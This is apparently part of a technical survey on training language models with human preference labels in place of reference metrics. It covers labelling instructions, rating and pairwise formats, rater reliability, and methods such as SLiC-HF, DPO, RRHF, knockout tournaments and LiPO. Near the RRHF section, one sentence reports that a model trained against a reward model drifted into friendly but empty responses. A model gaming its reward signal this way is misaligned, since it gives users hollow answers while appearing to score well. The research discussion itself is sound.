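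Those readers never compared either model with the references, so the claim that models beat the references rests on automatic scorers. There is some reason to distrust such scorers on this question. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language-model judge ranked human-corrected machine translations first or second in every language pair, but ranked human translations written from scratch in the middle. Perhaps the corrected versions were more polished. Or the judge may have penalised the freer choices of people who translate from scratch, which would also lower the scores of human references.

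Human judgements from later years support the claim, at least for some languages. *REBEAL* (2026) examines evaluations from the annual WMT translation conference, in which experts mark every error in a translation and rate its severity. In 2022 and 2023 the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 the four references for three pairs ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th (one pair had two references). Experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair. In a separate human evaluation in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the reference scored 72.9 out of 100, behind two translation systems that scored 75.9 and 74.5.

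### How current metrics do

The largest recent test is more favourable to reference metrics than the TL;DR study is. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of scorers with human ratings in 14 language pairs that had references. In the table below, the single-passage column shows how often a scorer ordered two translations of the same passage as people did. People's ratings include ties, so chance agreement isn't 50%. The last column shows how well a scorer ranked whole translation systems.

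| Scorer | What it reads | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (similarity of meaning) | Translation and reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF (shared runs of characters) | Translation and reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BLEU | Translation and reference | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | Translation and source | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 as judge | Translation and source | 0.352 | 0.833 |
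| Sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.494 | 0.572 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, but simple reference metrics did better at ranking translations of a single passage. Training needs the second ability, so on these figures a translation team would have had a worse training signal if it had replaced chrF with either judge. The result surprised the organisers, who could not fully explain it. They had chosen harder and longer texts than in earlier years, and a wider range of languages. Both language models used as judges are now well behind the best.

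The last row shows how little the leading metrics achieved on single passages. Sentinel-cand, which was deliberately built to read neither the source nor the reference and so can't detect whether a translation is correct, still scored within 7 points of the best metric. As with the length rule in the TL;DR study, most of a metric's apparent skill was available without looking at the reference. The WMT pairs also came from about 20 different systems, and candidates from a single model would probably be harder to rank.

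Lavie and colleagues found that training against a metric makes it agree less with people. Some of the translation systems had probably been tuned to score well on COMET, a metric trained on human ratings. When the researchers removed the systems likely to have been tuned, COMET's agreement with human rankings of whole systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed. A metric that passes the agreement test before training may therefore fail it afterwards, so the team should repeat the test on the new model's outputs.

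### Poor references or poor matching

Defenders of reference metrics could blame these failures on bad references and propose writing better ones. A good deal of evidence supports them. On CNN/DailyMail, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. Most of that gap came from length, but a small gap remained after they corrected for it. They read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the reference lost by the widest margins. Thirteen of the references left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that readers had seen the headline, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. Changing how a metric matches text to these references would not fix either fault.

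The WMT25 results also allow a rough test of whether reference quality matters. People ranked the human reference above every system in some language pairs and around the middle in others. In the second group, the agreement of overlap and similarity metrics with people's rankings of systems was lower by about 0.15. Several LLM judges that read no reference did better in that group, by 0.11 to 0.20. However, the groups contain different languages, and the judges' gains suggest that something besides reference quality differed between them. The second group consists of languages that language models handle well, such as Russian and Chinese.

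Text matching also causes disagreement, because it can penalize an output that has the right meaning in different words. *Beyond Text Matching* (2026), which studies models that explain compiled software, found that traditional metrics and LLM judges disagreed partly for this reason and partly because some references were incomplete or of low quality. Extra references help with the matching problem because they cover more wordings. In tests by Chang and colleagues, BLEU's agreement with people rose to 74.2% with five references per input.

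A team can find out whether the fault lies in the references or in how the metric matches outputs to them by adding the reference to the human comparisons as an unlabelled candidate. If people usually prefer the reference to the model's output and the metric still agrees with them poorly, the matching is at fault, and a metric that compares meaning or uses several references may be enough. If people usually prefer the model's output, the references are too weak for this model. The team could pay for better ones, but those may be too weak for the next model. Preference labels don't require anyone to write a better answer than the model can.

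## Defining "better" when no reference text sets the target

A team that trains against references doesn't have to define a good output. The people who wrote the TL;DR summaries on Reddit decided how long to make them, what to leave out and what tone to take, and ROUGE gives candidates higher scores for matching those choices. A team that switches to preference labels has to make those choices itself, through the instructions it gives labellers, the labellers it picks and the format of their answers.

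### Four sets of instructions

Stiennon and colleagues wanted Reddit summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible by their own judgement, which they based on how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary. Three later projects dealt with general assistants, which answer all kinds of requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to label outputs for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used crowdworkers to train an assistant at Anthropic. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe an Nvidia dataset of about 40,000 pairs labelled by more than 6,400 people.

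| Project | What makes a candidate better | When criteria conflict | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision, style | Criteria earlier in the list generally weigh more | Under 48 tokens |
| InstructGPT | Helpful, truthful, harmless | Helpfulness first for training labels, truthfulness and harmlessness first in final tests | Not overly long or rambling |
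| Anthropic's assistant | More helpful and honest (a separate task collects the more harmful response) | The worker's own judgement | Concise for practical requests |
| HelpSteer3 | Overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity | In that order | Usually irrelevant, but can break a tie |

Stiennon and colleagues told labellers that there were no fixed rules for trading one criterion against another, and that they would learn through practice and feedback. The researchers had reached their own definition of "better" in much the same way, by comparing many summaries and discussing their disagreements before drafting any instructions.

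Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training labels, because putting safety first would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. In the final tests they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since they cared most about these. Labellers could still prefer a less truthful or more harmful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly worse on the other two criteria, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. Labellers could therefore prefer a helpful answer to a risky request in training but reject it in the final tests.

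Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They collected the two kinds of judgement separately, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A reward model trained on both sets of labels learned to handle both. Instructions change the labels only if workers are able and willing to follow them. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful and asked them to check specific claims, but workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

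The HelpSteer3 guidelines are the most detailed of the four. In one example, a user asks who won Euro 2024 in football. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets both right but names England. Wang and colleagues told annotators to prefer the first response because they should judge the overall effect of the mistakes, not their number. They also said that length should usually have no direct effect on the choice. Even so, 31% of the written justifications contained a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough". Some of those annotators probably meant that a response left out something important, which they were told to penalize, so the figure doesn't prove that they broke the rule on length.

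Other teams deliberately leave more of the definition to the labellers. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries labelled responses according to their own opinions instead of a rubric. The 16 annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had definitions of the criteria but no weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade the criteria off. This makes sense for a team that wants to learn what users like, but a team that already knows what it wants, such as summaries without invented facts, needs to tell its labellers.

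Raters still need judgement when each criterion has a numerical weight. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers received weights of 0.7071 each for helpfulness and suitable length, but they still had to decide how much extra help would justify an extra paragraph.

### One question, two good answers

Suppose a user asks, "Can I put my cast-iron pan in the dishwasher?", and the model writes two candidates:

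- Short: "No, it will rust. Wash it by hand and dry it straight away."
- Detailed: "No. The dishwasher will strip the seasoning, the layer of baked-on oil that protects the iron, and the pan will rust. Wash it by hand, dry it over a low heat and rub in a little oil. If it has already rusted, scrub it with steel wool and bake on a new layer."

Both are correct, and both answer the question. Three invented sets of instructions lead the same careful labeller to three different labels:

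| Instruction | Label |
|---|---|
| Prefer the answer that tells the user what to do in the fewest words. | Short wins |
| Prefer the answer that covers more of what the user needs to look after the pan. | Detailed wins |
| Judge only whether each answer is correct and addresses the question. If both are and do, mark a tie. | Tie |

None of these labels is a mistake, so training labellers better wouldn't remove the difference. The instruction to use the fewest words resembles the guidance from Bai and colleagues, who told workers that someone with a practical request just wants a concise response. The instruction that leads to a tie is close to the HelpSteer3 rule on length, but HelpSteer3 has no tie option. Wang and colleagues told annotators who thought two responses were tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, so the tie would become a narrow win for the short answer.

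Depending on the labelling instructions, a ranking loss would make either the short answer or the detailed one more probable. Over thousands of similar pairs, one sentence in those instructions could determine how long the model's answers usually are. With a reference text, whoever wrote it would have made that decision. ROUGE would tend to favour the short candidate if that person wrote one line, and the detailed candidate if they wrote a paragraph.

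### Who does the judging

Because instructions leave so much open, the choice of labellers also helps define "better". Ouyang and colleagues selected people partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' own. They describe the resulting model as aligned to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality of their writing, expecting good writers to judge well too, and did not filter them by agreement.

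The two projects also differed in who wrote the requests. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model, so they knew what they wanted. Most of the InstructGPT requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the labellers had to guess what those customers meant. Labellers may also need to know the subject of a specialist request. Wang and colleagues required relevant degrees for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for other languages.

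### Choosing the answer format

The simplest format is a forced choice between two candidates. A labeller who sees no difference still has to pick a winner, and that single label looks the same as one from an easy comparison. The research-report project allowed no ties, but at least three people judged each pair and the majority decided. Annotators could also say how confident they were, and the team sent low-confidence pairs back for relabelling.

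Adding a tie option avoids this, although the team must then decide how to handle ties in training. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties when two outputs seem about equally good. They also had labellers rank between four and nine outputs at once, which saves reading time because ranking four outputs yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. But a tie doesn't show whether both candidates are good or both are bad. HelpSteer3 has a separate option for pairs in which neither response is valid.

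Labellers can also say how strongly they prefer the winner. HelpSteer3 lets them mark either response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point confidence scale. These ratings recover some of the information ROUGE scores gave about the size of the gap between two texts, but teams often use little of it. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped their reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that keeping them was still better than leaving them out.

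Labellers may also disagree about what "much better" means. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI, who labelled the general, science and code pairs, mostly chose "better", while those from Translated, who labelled the pairs in other languages, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the requests in other languages were easier and so produced more similar responses. In either case, a loss that requires a larger margin for stronger preferences would treat the two groups' labels differently.

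The last option is to have people rate each candidate separately and then compare the ratings in pairs. If candidate A gets 4 out of 5 and candidate B gets 2, A wins. If both get 4, they tie. The ratings also show how good the winner is.

The drawback is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose a strict rater, whose ratings average 2.5, gives candidate A a 3, while a generous rater, whose ratings average 4.2, gives candidate B a 4. The raw ratings make B the winner, although A is above its rater's average and B is below its rater's. The usual correction is

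normalised rating = (rating − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely that person's ratings vary. If it is 1 for both raters, A gets +0.5 and B gets −0.2, so A wins. The correction assumes that both raters saw candidates of similar quality overall. Having the same person rate both candidates avoids most of the problem.

### Whether pairs are more reliable than ratings

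People often assume that comparing two texts is easier than rating one, and so gives more reliable labels. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, using translations of TED talks from German into English. They chose 400 pairs of translations, each pair similar in length but different in quality, as measured by overlap with a reference. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the pairs and could state no preference. None saw a reference.

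Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| | Ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters, all data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, ratings normalised | 0.28 | – |
| Between raters, after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
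| Between raters, after dropping contentious translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The ratings in the third and fourth rows are also normalised. On the full data, the two formats were about equally reliable. Ratings were more reliable once the researchers dropped people who often contradicted themselves, but that left only 8 of the 16 people who gave ratings and 5 of the 14 who compared pairs. Pairs were slightly more reliable when the researchers instead dropped the most contentious translations. People also agreed with themselves more on pairs, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study gives little reason to think either format is much more reliable, but it undermines the assumption that pairs always are.

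Ratings had a clearer advantage in training. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the pairs, then used each to improve a translation model that started at 27.0 BLEU. The ratings raised it to 28.1 and the pairs to 27.8. Replacing the students' judgements with scores computed from references gave nearly the same results, which suggests the advantage came from the extra information in a graded score and not from careless comparisons. However, the gap is small, both reward models were also trained on 90,000 translations scored by BLEU, and the final test measured only overlap with references.

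WMT's human evaluation has moved between scoring translations and ranking them. In 2006 raters scored translations on a five-point scale. From 2007 they ranked up to five translations against one another, which had produced better rater agreement than scales, according to *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020). After a trial in 2016, WMT switched to *direct assessment*, in which a rater sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100.

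*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) attributes WMT's switch from pairwise comparisons to ratings to the number of comparisons needed. Comparing every pair among n systems takes n(n − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 systems and 190 for 20, while the number of ratings grows in proportion to the number of systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) notes that the results of the two formats had a correlation above 0.9, so WMT seems to have lost little by switching.

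This shows that ratings can replace pairwise comparisons for ranking whole systems, but training needs labels for single outputs. According to *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), direct assessment is reliable for a single translation only with 15 or more ratings. Collecting that many for thousands of candidates would be expensive. WMT's raters also scored each translation against a reference, which gave them a fixed target that people labelling assistants' responses don't have.

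As translation models improved, direct assessment sometimes ranked good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT switched to having professional translators mark errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had found that WMT's earlier ratings, which for Chinese to English came from crowdworkers, correlated poorly with professional translators' error marks. The professionals rated human translations well above machine ones. Both the raters and the task had changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the format, but it suggests that the choice of format should take the raters into account. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* has since argued for returning to pairwise comparison, which it describes as simpler and more intuitive.

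A team could settle the question for its own task with a small trial. The same people would label about 100 pairs in both formats, then label them again a week or two later. The team would then check which format led people to contradict themselves less often.

### Giving up a fixed target

Preference labels take extra work, but they let a team train on tasks that have no natural reference. About 57% of the InstructGPT requests asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering, where automatic metrics work better. Training on preferences can also produce responses that people prefer to human-written ones. Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the model's responses about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn that this may not hold for real-world tasks.

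A team that replaces references with preference labels gives up a target that anyone can inspect. An outsider who has the references and the ROUGE code can reproduce every score and read the texts that the model is learning to resemble. If the team uses preference labels instead, the outsider can read the labelling instructions and the existing labels, but can't find out how the original labellers would have judged a new pair. A published reward model gives repeatable scores, but it only approximates the labellers' judgements, and nobody can read its standard of quality the way they can read a reference.

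The target can also change during a project. Ouyang and colleagues revised their labelling instructions, and Bai and colleagues' pool of crowdworkers changed. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including in most batches some comparisons between references and summaries from the same supervised model. A change in how often the references won would probably have meant that the labellers' standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant. A team without references can do the same with any two fixed sets of outputs, and should record the version of the instructions used for each label.

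## Recovering an order over candidates from pairwise labels

A reference metric scores every candidate and so orders every pair, whereas a preference label orders only one pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard preference dataset as a list of inputs, each with one preferred and one dispreferred response. An input with m candidates has m(m − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so if the model writes eight candidates and the team collects one label, 27 of the 28 pairs are unlabelled.

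Some labels follow from others, so the team could get a full order of the eight candidates without collecting all 28. It would still need at least 16 labels, even if every label were right, because eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders and 15 labels can distinguish at most 32,768 of them.

Teams have four main ways to deal with this. They can train on the labelled pair and ignore the rest, ask people to rank several candidates at once, run a knockout tournament, or train a reward model that scores every candidate.

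### Training on the labelled pair alone

SLiC-HF is the most direct replacement of a metric with human preferences. Zhao and colleagues kept SLiC's rank loss and changed only where the order comes from:

loss = max(0, δ − log P(winner) + log P(loser)) − λ × log P(target)

With the margin δ set to 1, the ranking part of the loss reaches zero once the winner is about 2.7 times as probable as the loser. The other part, weighted by λ, is ordinary training on a target text.

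The simplest version uses about 64,000 human-labelled pairs from the TL;DR project. The summaries in those pairs came from other models, not from the 770-million-parameter T5 model that Zhao and colleagues were training. The loss fell as expected, but T5's summaries kept getting longer. The researchers suspect that the labelled summaries were too unlike T5's own. They used a ranking model, trained on the same labels, to pick the best version saved during training. That version's summaries averaged 41 words, up from 24 before preference training, and the ranking model ranked them above the references 82.92% of the time. This suggests that a team can reuse old labels for a new model, but needs some way to decide when to stop training.

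DPO also trains on single pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to raise the reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. If P₀ is the starting model's probability and r is the reward, the model that best meets this goal has

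P(output) = P₀(output) × exp(r(output) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that input add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(output) = β × ln(P(output) ÷ P₀(output)) + β × ln Z

Z is very expensive to estimate, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so Z cancels. Substituting that difference into the usual reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

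−ln sigmoid(β × [ln(P(winner) ÷ P₀(winner)) − ln(P(loser) ÷ P₀(loser))])

The generator now also serves as a reward model. Its score for a candidate depends on how much more probable the candidate has become since training began.

Suppose β is 0.1, and the starting model gives the winner a log-probability of −60 and the loser −55. Before any training, P equals P₀ for both, so the loss is −ln sigmoid(0), or 0.69. Later the winner has risen by 3 to −57 and the loser has fallen by 3 to −58, so the bracket is 6 and the loss is −ln sigmoid(0.6), or 0.44. The ranking part of the SLiC-HF loss falls from 6 to 0 and stops widening the gap, because the winner now leads by the required margin of 1. DPO continues to widen the gap, but the weight on its update is now proportional to sigmoid(−0.6), or 0.35, compared with 0.5 at the start.

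The DPO loss does not depend on how much better the winner was. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and a gradient weight of 0.5, whether the labeller saw a huge difference or almost none. After that, the weight depends on how the model has come to rank the pair. SLiC's margin loss, by contrast, could require a larger log-probability margin for a larger gap in ROUGE.

Training on one labeled pair per input still works well. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Stiennon and colleagues had used. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. These results don't show whether more labels per input would have helped.

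### Having people rank several candidates

The InstructGPT team got 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs, but these pairs contain less information than 36 separate labels, because 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish all 362,880 possible orders. One ranking mistake can also affect several pairs. A labeller who wrongly puts the best output last gets eight pairs wrong.

The overlap between pairs caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each output could appear in up to eight separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one request together and averaging the loss:

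loss for one request = −(1 ÷ number of pairs) × sum over pairs of ln sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser))

The reward model then processes each output only once, so nine outputs take nine passes instead of at least one for each of their 36 pairs. Averaging also prevents requests with more outputs from contributing more to the total loss, as Lambert explains. A request with nine outputs has six times as many pairs as one with four.

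Teams usually train a model on the human labels, then use it to compare and rank the generator's new outputs.

### Running a knockout tournament

The main version of SLiC-HF uses T5 to generate eight candidate summaries for each post. A ranking model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the TL;DR labels, reads the post and two summaries and picks one. In a knockout tournament, the model compares the eight candidates in four pairs, then the four winners in two pairs, then the last two. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so a tournament among m candidates always takes m − 1 comparisons. Here that gives seven winner–loser pairs for the rank loss.

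Zhao and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. The last column shows how often the ranking model preferred the result to the reference.

| Training | Source of the texts or pairs | Words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised training | – | 24 | 44.96% |
| Ordinary training on winners | Human labels | 31 | 51.65% |
| Ordinary training on the best of eight | Tournament | 28 | 65.43% |
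| SLiC-HF | Human labels | 41 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF | Eight candidates, scored by a reward model | 38 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF | Eight candidates, tournament | 38 | 86.21% |

The two tournament rows differ by about 21 points. Both use the same ranking model and eight candidates per post, but only SLiC-HF also trains on the losing candidates. Some of the gain may come from length, since its summaries were ten words longer.

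The tournament version scored about 3 points higher than training directly on the human labels, but this lead disappeared when a separate reward model chose the pairs. The lead may therefore come from using one ranking model both to train and to judge. Using the model's own candidates had a clearer advantage in that training was stable and output length settled.

Human judgements support the tournament version more strongly. In the test on 100 posts, people chose its summary 73% of the time, the reference 13%, the starting model's summary 5%, and the summary of a model given further ordinary training 5%. They had no favourite in the rest. On average, they rated SLiC-HF's summaries 3.82 out of 5 and the references 3.17. In another test, people preferred SLiC-HF to the 6-billion-parameter PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues 66% of the time. But SLiC-HF's summaries were about four words longer,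 and at similar lengths the two systems did about equally well.

SLiC-HF can also do without references in its other loss term. When the tournament winner, one of the model's own candidates, replaced the reference as the target text, the win rate was 85.51%, almost the same as before.

### How often the best candidate wins

A single-elimination tournament among eight candidates compares 7 of the 28 pairs. If the verdicts are consistent, they determine the order of 12 pairs and leave 16 unknown. The champion ranks above the other seven candidates, the losing finalist above three, and each losing semi-finalist above one. Even with a perfect judge, the tournament might not identify the second-best candidate, because in a random draw it has a 3/7 chance of meeting the best before the final.

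Real judges make mistakes. The ranking model in SLiC-HF agreed with the human label on 73.23% of held-out pairs. If the best candidate wins each match with probability 0.73, its chance of surviving all three rounds is

0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.39

That is about three times the chance of picking the best candidate at random, but some other candidate still wins 61% of the time. More candidates mean more rounds, and more chances to lose:

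| Chance of winning each match | 8 candidates | 16 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 27% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.73 | 39% | 28% | 15% |
| 0.85 | 61% | 52% | 38% |

The top and bottom rows match the range of agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues found in the TL;DR project, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, as in a training tournament. However, a judge that matches noisy human labels 73% of the time may pick the truly better candidate more often than that. The calculation also assumes that every opponent is equally hard to beat. The 39% therefore illustrates how errors build up and is not an estimate for SLiC-HF.

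Asking three people to judge each match would help. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 82% of the time, and the best candidate wins the tournament 55% of the time. This takes up to 21 labels, fewer than the 28 needed to label every pair once. Asking one model three times would help less, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes.

These upsets matter most if the team trains only on the champion, because a wrong champion then wastes the whole tournament. The rank loss uses each match separately, so at 73% accuracy about five of the seven pairs are right, whoever wins the final. Raising the number of candidates from 8 to 64 increased SLiC-HF's win rate only from 86.21% to 86.41%. The extra rounds may be one reason the gain was so small, but the win rate may also have been close to the maximum possible with this model and judge.

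The draw can also cause errors, because two strong candidates may meet in the first round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk in *ArenaRL* by seeding the tournament. They first compare every candidate with an *anchor*, the output the model produces when it always takes the most probable next token, and use the results to keep the strongest candidates apart in the early rounds. They tested five formats by training a travel-planning model on groups of eight candidates, with a language model as judge, and measuring how often the trained model beat a fixed set of answers.

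| Format | Comparisons for eight candidates | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training on rankings | 0 | 16.4% |
| Each candidate against the anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (candidates with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded tournament came within half a point of comparing every pair, at half the cost. The test had only 250 requests, so gaps of two or three points could be chance. Every format still did much better than no training on rankings, and the results give little reason to collect all 28 comparisons.

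### Scoring every candidate

A reward model needs to score each candidate only once. Sorting the scores of eight candidates orders all 28 pairs, as the reference-based metric did before human labels replaced it.

Scoring each text separately may reduce accuracy a little. In the SLiC-HF experiments, the reward model agreed with human labels on 71.34% of held-out pairs, about 2 points less than the ranking model, which took both summaries as input. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from turning judgements about pairs into scores for single texts. But their reward model was unusual in being trained to label each winner "Good" and each loser "Bad", so a good summary that had lost to a better one counted as bad. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't have this problem, since it requires only that the winner score higher.

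At 71% agreement, a reward model would order about 8 of 28 pairs differently from people. ROUGE, which reached 57% agreement on the supervised models' TL;DR summaries, would order about 12 differently. The held-out pairs came from a mixture of models, so both scorers would probably do worse on close candidates from a single model.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, used a reward model to extend a dataset with one label per conversation. Anthropic's dataset supplied a preferred and a rejected response for each conversation. The researchers had Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, write four more, which raised the number of pairs from 1 to 15. A reward model trained on the same dataset scored all six responses. RRHF then applied BRIO's ranking loss without the margins:

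ranking loss = sum over pairs of max(0, p(lower-scored) − p(higher-scored))

where p is a response's average log-probability per token. A pair stops adding to the loss as soon as the model has it in the right order, even by a tiny amount. The researchers dropped the margins because the results were good without them and tuning them took time. They added ordinary training on the highest-scoring response, with the same weight as the ranking loss. Weighting the ranking loss 10 or 100 times as heavily, as BRIO's results suggested, made the model worse in early tests.

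Training on the four additional responses as well as the two in the dataset raised the model's average reward from −1.31 to about −1.03. Removing the ranking loss, in a version that sampled slightly differently, lowered the average from −1.03 to −1.14. These numbers have no absolute meaning, but for comparison, the dataset's preferred responses averaged −1.24.

In 100 human comparisons with a PPO model trained on the same reward model, RRHF won 27, tied 48 and lost 25. It matched PPO with a simpler procedure that needs one or two models in memory during training, while PPO needs four. Against the dataset's preferred responses, RRHF won 59, tied 30 and lost 11.

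The candidates limit what this kind of training can achieve. Yuan and colleagues found that the trained model's average reward was close to the average for the best candidate in each set, and they describe RRHF as learning from the best of n samples. Repeating the procedure with new candidates from the trained model raised the average to −0.96, and a third round raised it to −0.94. When the model instead generated new candidates throughout training, the reward rose to 0.34, but the responses became friendly and empty, which is a typical reward-model failure.

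A team can also compute scores from a partial set of comparisons without training a reward model. Counting wins would be unfair because candidates face different opponents. Suppose the strongest candidate is known to beat the weakest at odds of nine to one. Candidate E has met only the strongest and won one match in three, while candidate F has met only the weakest and won two in three. F has the better record, but under the Bradley–Terry model E has half the strength of the strongest candidate and F has twice that of the weakest. If the weakest has a strength of 1, the strongest has 9, E has 4.5 and F has 2, so E should beat F 69% of the time.

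Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Arena*, fit the model this way to rank eight solutions to a problem when an automatic checker can't separate them because all are right or all are wrong. A language model judge compares each new solution with the current best, worst and median, which takes at most 18 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. They penalize extreme scores because a solution that won every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. Models trained on these rankings averaged 53.9 on six mathematics, science and coding tests. The average was 53.5 when the judge compared every pair and 51.3 when it scored each solution on its own. The lower average for individual scoring may partly reflect the scoring scale, since the rubric was similar to one that allowed only 0, 0.5 or 1 and would have produced many ties.

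If people are doing the comparing, a team can also save labels by using earlier labels to choose the next pairs. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated noisy labels on 100 items with known hidden values. Their best method chose pairs whose outcome was still uncertain, since a comparison that one item is almost certain to win adds little information. Choosing pairs at random and fitting a Bradley–Terry model took more than 17,500 comparisons to do better. However, the simulated labellers followed a simple formula, which real ones may not. Choosing pairs this way also means waiting for one round of labels before sending out the next, and it favours close pairs, which people find hardest to judge.

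### Losses that use the whole list

Once a team has an order over all its candidates, it can feed every pair into DPO or the rank loss. It can also use a loss that treats the list as a whole. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to lists by supposing that someone picks the best candidate from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three candidates with scores a, b and c, the probability of the order A, B, C is

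[e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b + e^c)] × [e^b ÷ (e^b + e^c)]

In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether losses that treat the list of candidates as a whole help. They had a ranking model compare every pair among eight candidates, and scored each candidate by its average chance of winning. On TL;DR, the ranking model preferred summaries from training on the Plackett–Luce loss to the target texts 88.3% of the time, compared with 88.5% for DPO on all the pairs, so treating the list as a whole brought no improvement by itself.

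Another loss, LiPO-λ, reached 90.6%. It is DPO's loss with a weight on each pair:

weight = |2^s(i) − 2^s(j)| × |1 ÷ log(1 + rank i) − 1 ÷ log(1 + rank j)|

Here s is a candidate's score, and the ranks are those the model currently assigns. A pair gets more weight when its scores are far apart and when it includes a candidate near the top of the list. For example, DPO treats three candidates with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as three with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. LiPO-λ gives the pair of best and worst about 50 times as much weight in the first set, if their ranks are the same in both.

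People also preferred LiPO-λ. When they compared summaries from all three methods, they chose LiPO-λ's 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the Plackett–Luce model's 16%. The lead was smaller on Anthropic's conversations, where they chose LiPO-λ's responses 27% of the time, against 20% for each of the other two. Replacing either half of the weight with a constant made the results worse, which is some evidence that the size of the gap is useful. SLiC's experiments with ROUGE had found no such benefit, perhaps because a gap in ROUGE is a weaker sign of quality than a gap in the chance of winning.

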